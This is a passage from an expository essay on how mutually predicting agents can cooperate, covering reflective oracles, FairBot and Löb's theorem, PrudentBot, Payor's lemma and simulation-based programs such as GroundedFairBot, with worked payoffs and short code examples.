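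With these payoffs, Moriarty's program outputs 1 with probability (1 + 5*h*)/6, which is above half when *h* is above 0.4. Holmes's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − 5*m*/6, which is above half when *m* is below 0.6. The only answers that obey the rules send Moriarty to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution. If the oracle always sent Moriarty to Dover, for example, *m* would be 1. Holmes's program would then output 1 only a sixth of the time, and the oracle would have to send Holmes to Canterbury. Then *h* would be 0, so Moriarty's program would also output 1 only a sixth of the time, and the oracle should have sent him to Canterbury.

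Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, in general, players who choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle obeys its rules on the questions they ask. They also proved that a reflective oracle exists. Their proof uses an extension of the fixed-point theorem in Nash's first proof to infinitely many dimensions, because there are infinitely many questions to settle at once.

Binmore remarked that a machine can predict its opponents, but not perfectly if it also takes part in the game. Players with a reflective oracle can predict their opponents while taking part, but they get probabilities instead of certainties. They also need no special theory of games, since they can ask the oracle about an opponent as they would about any other part of the environment.

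### Lists that contain their own best responses

A year later, Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build the list that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires. It contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can play, including every strategy that an ordinary program can play. A player with beliefs about the whole list can find a best response by querying the oracle, so that response is already on the list and no new strategies have to be added.

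Programs that run forever would normally spoil this, because nobody can remove them all from the list. The oracle handles them much as Rubinstein's default actions do. If a program has a 10% chance of never answering, the oracle assigns that 10% to one or other of the possible answers, and does so consistently wherever the program comes up.

Leike and colleagues mainly considered players who don't know what game they are in. For these players a grain of truth is not enough, because a player who thinks a move might be disastrous may never try it and so never learn that it is harmless. They avoided this with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random in proportion to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Players who do this come ever closer to playing best responses to one another.

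This left Kalai and Lehrer's own question, about players who know the game and simply do what seems best, without a full answer. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper, say that the earlier work did not correctly formulate or prove a solution, and they supply one. They also explain why the impossibility results do not apply to their list. The list violates Nachbar's condition on deterministic strategies because it contains a strategy that in each round *t* does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the *t*-th program on the list. This strategy is therefore certain to differ from every deterministic program in at least one round. Foster and Young's argument does not apply because the list cannot accommodate payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle has freedom in how it treats programs that never answer, which can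 make two actions exactly equal in value.

### Agents that predict themselves

A reflective oracle ends the regress but doesn't make the players more cooperative. Fallenstein and colleagues built their players on causal decision theory, so the oracle can only lead them to a Nash equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section has just one, in which both players keep what they have and get 1 each.

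Meulemans and colleagues replace the ordinary Bayesian agent, which has beliefs about its environment and simply chooses its own actions, with an embedded Bayesian agent, which has beliefs about a whole universe that includes itself. The embedded agent predicts its own actions too, so it can treat what it does as evidence about what similar agents will do. If it faces its own copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it expects the copy to match its choice, so it expects 3 from giving and 1 from keeping. If it is less sure and puts the probability of a match at *q*, giving is better when *q* is above two-thirds, the same threshold as for the reliable predictor in acausal trade.

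This is evidential decision theory, and anyone who thinks that only the effects of an action should count will reject it here as before. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds an explanation of where the expected match could come from. The agents begin by giving more weight to universes that shorter programs can generate. A universe with two similar agents takes less code than one with two unrelated agents, because the similar agents can share code. So the agents start out expecting some similarity between themselves and others. How much they expect depends on the programming language used to measure program length, although Meulemans and colleagues prove that no choice of language removes this expectation entirely.

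These agents also need a grain of truth, and their list now has to contain universes with agents like themselves. Such a list can be built with reflective oracles or with a new construction, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can predict universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Agents can ask it only a limited number of questions at each step, so they have to approximate the best action, and the approximation improves over time. Agents that always look the same number of steps ahead may never settle on a best response, even with a grain of truth.

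The agents are sure to reach a subjective equilibrium, in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs. These beliefs become accurate about what actually happens, but beliefs about actions that nobody takes remain untested. Two agents might keep their caps forever because each believes that a gift would go unreturned, and neither would learn whether it was wrong. Further conditions are needed to reach an equilibrium in which each agent is right about its similarity to the others.

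### Which fixed point?

The chase is an unusually easy example because it has only one equilibrium. Ann and Bob's game has three: up and left, down and right, and one in which both choose at random. The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not single out any of them.

The two programs that each try to copy the other have the same problem when they use a reflective oracle. Suppose each asks the oracle whether the other cooperates more than half the time, and cooperates if the answer is yes. The programs no longer run forever, but what they do depends on which oracle they have. One valid oracle makes both cooperate, another makes both defect, and a third makes each cooperate exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues show that, in general, for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it, so choosing an oracle amounts to choosing an equilibrium.

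Different agents could therefore have different oracles, each of which would be correct if everyone used it. Suppose Ann's oracle predicts that she will play up and Bob will play left, while Bob's predicts down and right. Ann then plays up, Bob plays right, and both get nothing. All the results in which players predict each other and converge on an equilibrium assume that everyone uses the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say they find this critical assumption hard to justify, but suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

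No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, which means that a program can keep improving its approximations to their answers. But the program can't determine how close its current answer is, so an agent that acts on that answer risks acting on a wrong one. The problem is much easier for a finite set of questions that refer only to one another and that each need a limited number of calls to the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn such a set into an ordinary finite game whose equilibria supply the answers. An agent that knows which game it is in therefore doesn't need the whole oracle, which is why Holmes and Moriarty can manage with a few lines of algebra.

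The approximation in the limit also shows how separate agents could end up with different oracles. The program that Leike and colleagues describe lists all possible questions and searches a tree of partial answers, one question at a time. Two agents that ran the same program on the same list would get the same oracle. If one of them ordered the questions or tried the branches differently, it could get a different oracle, and neither agent would have made a mistake.

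Agents that meet repeatedly may notice such a mismatch, because they can watch what the others do and revise their beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that each player sees every move the other makes. Two civilizations that can never exchange a signal have no moves to watch, so they would have to reach the same fixed point by thought alone, much as Schelling's couple have to think of the same coffee bar, but with less in common to go on. Some solution might stand out to any sufficiently careful reasoner, for instance because it is the simplest. But Wyeth and colleagues list it as an open question how special reflective oracles are, even among the possible solutions to the grain-of-truth problem.

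## How can proofs take the place of simulation?

An agent that can read its partner's code can try to prove what the code will do without having to run it, which avoids the counting argument. Proof can also single out one fixed point when there are several, which a reflective oracle doesn't do by itself.

Most of this work concerns program games, in which each player submits a program that may read the other players' programs before it acts. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player would gain by replacing their own. Two copies of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, are an example. Tennenholtz arrived at essentially the same program that McAfee and Howard had in the 1980s.

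He also showed how such programs can sustain many other outcomes. Both players submit the same program, which specifies each player's part in the outcome and a punishment. The program plays its part if the opponent's code matches its own and punishes the opponent otherwise. Any outcome can then be an equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as it could against an opponent that punishes it.

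In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, the punishment is to keep one's cap, which holds the other player to 1. Suppose the bargain is that A gives 60% of the time and B always gives. A then expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, and B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. B would prefer a fairer deal, but submitting any other program would bring B at most 1. A could give as little as a third of the time, in which case B would expect exactly 1. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine which bargain the players strike. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

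Programs that compare text are also fragile in the way CliqueBot is, since one extra space is enough to make two of them defect against each other. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, as Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, noted in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two civilizations that have never communicated have no way to agree on an exact text.

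Looser checks of the program text can be exploited. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out for itself whether an unfamiliar opponent was worth cooperating with. Their answer was FairBot, the program from the first section that looks for a proof of its opponent's cooperation:

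```python
def FairBot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent(FairBot) == 'cooperate'"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Here `provable` searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic is enough because Gödel numbering turns statements about programs into statements about numbers.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it can prove directly from CooperateBot's code that CooperateBot will cooperate. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so it never gets a payoff of 0. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

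Now let one FairBot play another. Before reading on, it is worth guessing what they do.

Most people reason that neither FairBot can go first, because each cooperates only after it has found a proof that the other will. A proof about one would have to cover the other's search for a proof about the first, and so on, so it seems that they must either search forever or give up and defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do if each gave up after a fixed amount of searching. All of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself. The few who said the programs would cooperate argued only that cooperating would be better for them, which is not a reason for a proof to exist. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell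 (2022) report asking about 100 computer science students and faculty at several talks. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% expected both programs to defect.

In fact, both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev found the proof, which Barasz and colleagues published with his permission.

### Löb's theorem

The proof uses Löb's theorem, which the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, if a system proves "if □P, then P", where □P means "P is provable", then it also proves P.

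This result is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" sounds like ordinary trust in the system, and it seems safe to say about any statement. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Someone who has no idea whether it is true can still say that if arithmetic proves it, it is true. But if arithmetic could prove that conditional sentence, it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, and would therefore prove a false statement if the hypothesis were false. A sound system can prove that it is trustworthy about P only if it can prove P. Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency is the special case where P is a contradiction.

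Löb's theorem usually appears as a limit on what a system can prove about itself. It becomes useful when something makes a statement P true as soon as P is provable. The logician Raymond Smullyan told a story about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it, and argued from Löb's theorem that the cure must work.

FairBot's code does the same for cooperation. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Peano Arithmetic proves each of these lines:

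1. If □A, then B, and if □B, then A. This restates the code: each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. If □A and □B, then A and B. This joins the two halves of line 1.
3. If □(A and B), then □A and □B. A proof that both cooperate is easy to turn into a proof about either one.
4. If □(A and B), then A and B. This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

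So there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each program's search finds it, and both cooperate.

The proof doesn't use any simulation of either program. Line 1 needs only one fact about each program, and the regress never starts. To see where it went, we have to look inside Löb's theorem, whose proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues explain it for this case. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". A theorem of logic guarantees that arithmetic can express such a sentence. The argument then has four steps:

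1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. A proof can be very long, but checking it is mechanical, and a record of the check is itself a proof that Ψ is provable. Put that together with Ψ, and the result is a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do, by line 4 of the previous list.
3. So if Ψ is provable, both cooperate. But that is Ψ, which means that we have just proved Ψ.
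4. Since Ψ is provable, step 3 now gives the result that both cooperate.

The sentence about the late instructor in the first section expressed an endless chain of knowledge in a few words by referring to itself. Ψ does something similar for an endless chain of proofs.

Two FairBots have only one possible outcome, mutual cooperation, whereas the two programs from earlier that tried to copy each other had three with a reflective oracle. The argument for cooperation doesn't work with "defects" in place of "cooperates", even though mutual defection seems just as consistent at first. To get from "there is a proof that both defect" to "both defect", we would have to rule out a proof that both cooperate. That amounts to proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot do. Two FairBots cooperate because each one cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, and defects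 only if it finds none.

FairBot also avoids CliqueBot's fragility. It cooperates with FairBots in other programming languages, and even with FairBots that search for proofs in a different formal system, if both systems can prove everything in some common system strong enough for the argument. The two systems can contradict each other. For example, two FairBots would still cooperate if one used arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, and the other used arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent.

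A pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium, because a player facing FairBot gets 3 with a program that provably cooperates and at most 1 with any other. Critch uses the pair to challenge causal decision theory by imagining the two FairBots on separate computers, printing their answers at the same moment. Nothing that one prints can affect the other, so a causal decision theorist might say that a FairBot should print "defect" and get 4. But a program that printed "defect" would not be FairBot, and its opponent would have read different code and found no proof that it cooperates. A causal decision theorist can still submit FairBot, because the opponent reads the submitted program and the choice of program therefore affects what the opponent does. This reasoning doesn't apply to civilizations that cannot send each other anything.

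### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 from CooperateBot when it could have had 4. PrudentBot, also by Barasz and colleagues, collects the 4. It cooperates only if both of these are provable:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

The second test needs a slightly stronger system than the first, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires assuming consistency. With the extra axiom, both FairBot and PrudentBot pass the second test. The first test then leads to the same circular dependence as between two FairBots,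 so Löb's theorem gives cooperation again.

With the payoffs used earlier, the program in each row gets the following against the program in each column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
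| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column except CliqueBot's, where only a copy of CliqueBot can get 3.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting a program that always cooperates against the objection that it is unkind. They say people do it all the time without qualms, and that the name CooperateBot makes it too tempting to imagine a trusting person. Their example, which they admit is facetious, is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something that puts its host in hospital. It almost certainly won't, whatever the host does, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading it.

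PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent treats DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that any program of this family that considers only how the opponent treats it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot provably cooperates with such a program in return, so the program cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they could not find a definition of the best program that excluded such cases and was still meaningful.

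### Payor's lemma

Oesterheld describes another approach, a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate", and otherwise defects. Against a copy, "I cooperate" and "my opponent will cooperate" are the same statement, so the proof is trivial. The proof is still fairly easy if the opponent's code differs only in spacing.

"If I cooperate, you will" is a weak condition, because in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so any agent that defects satisfies it. A discussion under the LessWrong post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* suggests the stronger condition "if I *provably* cooperate, you will cooperate". An agent can't be exploited if it cooperates exactly when it can prove this stronger condition, because whenever it cooperates, there is also a proof that its partner does.

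*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* extends this to groups, using a lemma by James Payor. Let *x* be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, calls a group trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, meaning that if there is a proof that everyone will cooperate, then everyone will. The members follow a rule: if there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, they cooperate. In symbols, the rule is □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. Payor's lemma is that if a system proves the rule, it proves *x*. The proof takes six lines:

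| | Statement | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy. | An "if" sentence is true when its second half is true. |
| 2 | □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | If everyone provably cooperates, the group is provably trustworthy. | Add line 1 to the proof of *x*. |
| 3 | □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | If the group is provably trustworthy, everyone cooperates. | This is the rule. |
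| 4 | □*x* → *x* | The group is trustworthy. | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□*x* → *x*) | The group is provably trustworthy. | Lines 1 to 4 are the proof. |
| 6 | *x* | Everyone cooperates. | Lines 5 and 3 |

Line 4 is the premise of Löb's theorem, so the theorem could finish the argument there. But this isn't necessary, because the members act on a proof that the group is trustworthy, and lines 1 to 4 are such a proof. The argument therefore doesn't need a self-referring sentence like Ψ. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives a proof in six lines of logic, where Löb's theorem needs about eighteen. According to a comment under the post, the idea was for an agent to look at what its opponent is thinking, but to assume that whenever the opponent asks whether the agent will cooperate, the answer is yes. The agent then follows the regress for only one step.

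If a member could prove that there was no proof of cooperation, the rule would require it to cooperate, because □*x* would be false and □*x* → *x* would be automatically true. This never happens in a consistent system, since by Löb's theorem such a system cannot prove that any statement has no proof.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues define it, can't be run because it searches proofs of every length. When no proof exists, the search never ends and FairBot never returns "defect". They instead analyzed it as a formula in logic, and added that versions with a limit on proof length would behave the same way.

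Critch worked out the case of limited proof length in detail. His FairBot defects unless it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent cooperates. When *k* is small, this can fail even against simple opponents. With *k* = 10, FairBot defects against CooperateBot, because no proof that CooperateBot cooperates fits in 10 characters.

Two FairBots with a high enough limit still cooperate, by a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose a system proves, for every *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f*(*k*) grows faster than the logarithm of *k*, and the system can check its own proofs efficiently, then the system proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

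The logarithm comes from the space needed to write down *k*. Most of the proof is the same for every *k*, but it has to include the particular *k* that the programs use. Doubling *k* gives each FairBot twice as much room for a proof but adds only one binary digit to *k*, so the proof fits once *k* is large enough.

The two limits don't have to be equal. Critch proved that any two fair programs cooperate with each other if both limits are above some threshold. A program is fair if it provably cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The maximum length allowed for that proof has to increase with the length of the opponent's code, since a proof about a longer program is longer.

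It is less clear how many of the other results carry over. Barasz and colleagues expected all of their results to hold for limited programs with the right parameters. Eight years later, Critch and colleagues still listed the existence of a limited PrudentBot as an open problem, and they had no general method for calculating how high the limits have to be.

### Looking for the wrong proof

Critch and colleagues compare the limited FairBot with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), a program that seems friendlier. CUPOD searches for a proof of up to *k* characters that its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

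CUPOD defects only if it has proved that its opponent will defect, so if the proof system is sound, it never gets 4 while the other player gets 0. FairBot defects unless it has proved that its opponent will cooperate. One would therefore expect two CUPODs to be more likely to cooperate with each other than two FairBots.

But when *k* is large, two CUPODs defect against each other, and each gets 1. If there is a short enough proof that both defect, both find it and defect. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Oesterheld explains this by renaming the actions. Löb's argument doesn't depend on what "cooperate" and "defect" mean, so two programs that each do X if they can prove that the other does X, and otherwise do Y, will both do X. FairBot and CUPOD have the same circular structure, and the outcome depends on which action the programs need a proof for.

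Nobody had worked out what happens when a FairBot meets a CUPOD. Critch and colleagues conjecture that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, so CUPOD gets 0. Proving this would require showing that neither agent's search finds a proof, and logicians have fewer tools for that than for showing that a proof exists.

Critch and colleagues suggest that the same problem can arise between institutions. Two organizations may be cooperating only because neither knows enough about the other to predict that it will defect. If they become more transparent to each other, each may find grounds to expect defection, and that expectation could be self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt a policy like FairBot's before becoming more transparent.

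### Are proofs cheaper than simulations?

For very large agents, the main advantage of proofs over simulation is that they might take far less computation. Oesterheld had argued that mutual simulation is more efficient than mutual verification by proof. Critch and colleagues reply that mutual verification can be more efficient. If this held for civilizations, A could find out whether B would make a trade without running B, let alone A(B(A)).

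A chain of nested simulations takes more computation with every level. The proof that two FairBots cooperate covers the whole regress at once, and its length grows only with the logarithm of the programs' proof-search limits.

The programs that Critch and colleagues define search for a proof by going through all possible strings in alphabetical order and checking whether each one is a proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, far more than any computer could check, and a full proof would be much longer than that. The computation needed rises exponentially with the length of the proof. Barasz and colleagues had also warned that limited versions of their programs might need computations too long to be practical.

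Critch and colleagues answer that a search need not be alphabetical. If both FairBots try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second, because the bounded version of Löb's theorem holds for any order of search. They admit that this example is trivial. Somebody has to find the proof beforehand and put it first, and it has to fit the opponent's actual code. The more the programs can vary, the less useful a prepared proof is and the more the agents have to search. In 2022, it was an open problem whether two FairBots could find the proof and cooperate on an ordinary computer, using the search methods of existing proof software. Critch and colleagues conjectured that they could.

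A better search order also helps only when there is a proof to find. FairBot defects after its search fails, so against DefectBot it would check every string up to its limit, unless its programmer had added another way to stop. An agent that mostly meets unsuitable partners would run the full search repeatedly.

These resource requirements are for programs a few lines long. Löb's argument needs just one fact about B, that B will cooperate if there is a proof that A will, and in FairBot's case anyone can read this fact off the code. For a civilization, the fact would depend on how its governments, factions and machines would behave, and proving it would take a description of B detailed enough to settle the question. By Rice's theorem, no method can find such facts for every possible program. Simulation doesn't need such a proof, so given B's complete description and enough steps, A could simulate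 even the most complicated civilization until it makes its choice, provided that B isn't simulating A in return.

B could make A's task easier by handing the decision to a short program like FairBot. The proof about the program would then be short, but A would also need to establish that B would obey the program, and that would become the difficult part. Critch and colleagues describe a similar case in which two companies could bring about their cooperation by signing a statement that predicts it. Most of the work comes before the signing, when the companies adopt suitable policies and inspect each other's rules, culture and staff. Civilizations that can never make contact cannot carry out such inspections. They would have to infer from general principles that a partner of the right kind exists, which a proof about FairBot cannot establish.

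How much computation a proof takes therefore depends on the partner as well as the method. FairBots give other programs an incentive to be easy to understand, because a FairBot won't cooperate with a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyze. But unless civilizations have already responded to such incentives, a short proof about one of them may not exist. If one did exist, it would also show what civilization B does without anyone having to simulate the lives of its inhabitants.

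Oesterheld likes the work on proofs but has a similar doubt about real programs. He asked Filan, "what programs can one really prove things about?" Filan replied that the proofs are probably meant to represent good beliefs about the other agent, which may or may not be exact proofs. Oesterheld agreed, but said this makes the results more of a metaphor, with some distance between the mathematics and how cooperation would actually work.

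It is not settled how far these results hold for agents that rely on beliefs instead of proofs. Critch and colleagues argue that the results need only three abilities: agents must be able to express statements about numbers and programs, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the resources they use. They think any agent with highly general reasoning is likely to have all three. They also show that proofs can work for programs that act randomly. If each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least *q*, and cooperates with probability *q* if it finds one, both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, which is 90% when *q* is 0.95. But these programs are certain about the probabilities, and the problem is harder when the reasoning itself is uncertain.

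*Comparing Payor & Löb* gives a reason to think that Löb's theorem does not carry over to uncertain reasoning. With proofs, trust in one's beliefs about *x* leads to belief in *x*, but with probabilities it doesn't have to, because a person can be confident that their opinion about a statement is accurate while thinking the statement is probably false. The post also points out that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can fail because of small differences in the strength of the agents' proof systems, which should hardly matter to agents who are confident in both. It describes Payor's lemma as more promising with probabilities, but does not yet offer a general decision procedure that uses it.

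Agents that rely on beliefs also lose FairBot's guarantee of never getting 0, which holds as long as its proof system is sound. An agent that acts on a belief that is 95% likely to be right gets 0 one time in twenty. That may still be a good bet, but the agent needs a source for the belief. For a partner it has never observed, the obvious source is a model of how such a partner would decide, and if the partner is also modeling the agent, the regress starts again.

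## How can mutual simulation be made to stop?

Two programs that simulate each other can finish if each has a small chance of acting without simulating. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, used this idea to write a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

```python
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
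```

The last line runs the opponent and copies its move, as the non-halting programs in the second section did. The first two lines add a stop probability, ε. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and if the number is below ε, it cooperates without running its opponent.

Suppose that A and B both submit this program with ε = 0.1. A run might go as follows:

1. A draws 0.63 and starts a copy of B.
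2. The copy of B draws 0.27 and starts a copy of A.
3. The copy of A draws 0.88 and starts another copy of B.
4. This copy of B draws 0.04 and cooperates at once.

The copy of A then makes the same move, the first copy of B does what the copy of A did, and A cooperates. The real B draws its own random numbers, so it might run twenty levels of simulation or none. It cooperates too, because every chain ends in "cooperate" and each level passes that move up unchanged.

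The stop probability ε also determines which fixed point the programs reach. If two programs always copied each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would be equally consistent. Now let each program stop early and cooperate with probability ε, and otherwise copy the other. If *x* and *y* are the probabilities that A and B cooperate, then *x* = ε + (1 − ε)*y* and *y* = ε + (1 − ε)*x*, and the only solution is *x* = *y* = 1. If the programs defected when they stopped early, the only solution would be that both always defect.

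To find the average number of simulations, call it *N*. With probability ε, A starts none. Otherwise it starts one, and that copy is in the same position as A was, so it can expect to start *N* more below it. So *N* = (1 − ε)(1 + *N*), which gives

*N* = (1 − ε)/ε.

The average chain is 9 levels deep when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01. The chance that a chain reaches at least *k* levels is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks toward zero as *k* grows, so the program stops with probability 1. But there is no upper limit on how long it takes. With ε = 0.1, about one chain in 200 is at least 50 levels deep.

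Only one of the two programs needs a stop probability. If B always simulates, the chain of simulations still ends because each copy of A stops with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, running A then leads to 18 simulations on average, compared with 9 when both programs can stop.

### Why nobody gains by defecting

Suppose that A submits GroundedFairBot and B submits some other program, which always finishes and which cooperates with A with probability *p*. A cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise copies a run of B's program, so A cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. B gets 3 whenever A cooperates and keeps 1 whenever it defects itself. B can therefore expect

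3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

If ε is less than 2/3, B's expected payoff rises with *p*, so B does best by always cooperating, which brings it 3. If ε is exactly 2/3, B's expected payoff is 3 whatever it does. Two GroundedFairBots are therefore an equilibrium whenever ε is at most 2/3. B can't do better by cooperating only when it is a simulation, because A runs B's program on the same input that the real B receives.

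When ε is small, B does better by cooperating than by defecting. If ε is 0.1, B expects 3 if it always cooperates and 1.3 if it always defects. But unlike FairBot, GroundedFairBot gets 0 against DefectBot with probability ε.

Like FairBot, GroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan found this sad. Oesterheld wasn't sure it was a mistake, because a clever opponent might have a reason to submit CooperateBot. For instance, a player could choose at random from a list of programs in which the first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. Someone who faces the first program and defects can't be sure the second program isn't running the encounter as a test.

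GroundedFairBot and FairBot can also cooperate, although one simulates and the other looks for proofs. GroundedFairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's move, so it is certain to cooperate if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that GroundedFairBot will. A proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates would therefore lead it to cooperate, and by Löb's theorem it follows that it does. This means players who favor different methods don't have to agree on one beforehand. However, GroundedFairBot has to run FairBot's proof search, which could take far longer than running a copy of itself.

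### A repeated game in the agents' heads

Oesterheld points out that his program behaves like Tit for Tat. The deepest simulation, which cooperates at once, corresponds to the first round, the level above it to the second, and the real agents' choices to the last.

The match is exact if the repeated game has probability ε of ending after each round. The game then lasts 1/ε rounds on average, equal to (1 − ε)/ε simulations plus one real move. Only the last round counts in the program game, and each round reached has probability ε of being the last. A program's expected payoff is therefore ε times the total that the matching strategy would expect over the whole repeated game.

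Other strategies can be turned into programs in the same way, and Oesterheld proves that the programs inherit the strategies' properties. For example, a constant defector exploits Tit for Tat only in the first round, and it exploits GroundedFairBot only when GroundedFairBot stops without simulating it. In a game with many degrees of generosity, a program could always be slightly more generous than its simulated opponent, so generosity would increase with each level of simulation.

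This works only for strategies based solely on the opponent's last move. Grim trigger, which defects forever once the opponent has defected, depends on the whole history. Win-stay, lose-shift depends on the player's own last move as well as the opponent's. A program following either strategy would have to run more than one simulation at each level, which causes problems, as the three-player case below shows.

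Filan also objected that the simulations seem wasteful. As ε gets smaller, two GroundedFairBots simulate each other for longer, even though they always cooperate in the end. Oesterheld agreed, and in this February 2026 interview he suggested a shortcut. A program could analyze the two programs before running them, much as a compiler looks for ways to speed up code. If it recognized their structure, it could use a single random number to draw the depth from the right distribution, find the move of whichever agent stops at that depth, and apply the two agents' responses in turn. For two GroundedFairBots, the first move is "cooperate" and every response is to copy, so the result is "cooperate" at any depth and needs no further computation.

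The analysis could greatly reduce computation even if each response takes a lot of thought. If each agent's response is deterministic and depends only on the other's last move, then in the Prisoner's Dilemma each agent has two possible responses, one to cooperation and one to defection. A chain of a thousand levels would require computing at most four responses, plus the first move. But the analysis has to identify how the opponent's program works. Oesterheld had in mind checking for a few specific patterns, not a general search for proofs, and a civilization's decisions may not fit any pattern simple enough to check for.

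### Three players

The program needs to be different if there are three players and each wants to know what both of the others will do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows why the program fails if it is extended in the obvious way, by cooperating at once with probability ε and otherwise simulating both opponents.

Each simulation now starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new simulations, a quantity called the branching number. With ε = 0.1, it is 1.8. The expected number of simulations is then 1.8 at depth 1, 3.24 at depth 2 and about 357 at depth 10, so the expected total is infinite.

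The process could still stop by luck, if all its branches happened to end early. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability that it goes no deeper than *t* levels. It goes no deeper than 0 levels only if the program stops at once, so *f*(0) = ε. For greater depths, either the program stops at once or both of its simulations go no deeper than *t* − 1 levels, so

*f*(*t*) = ε + (1 − ε) *f*(*t* − 1)².

With ε = 0.1, the first few values are 0.1, 0.109 and 0.1107. They keep rising, but they never get past 1/9. If *f*(*t* − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), then *f*(*t*) is at most

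ε + (1 − ε) × ε²/(1 − ε)² = ε/(1 − ε).

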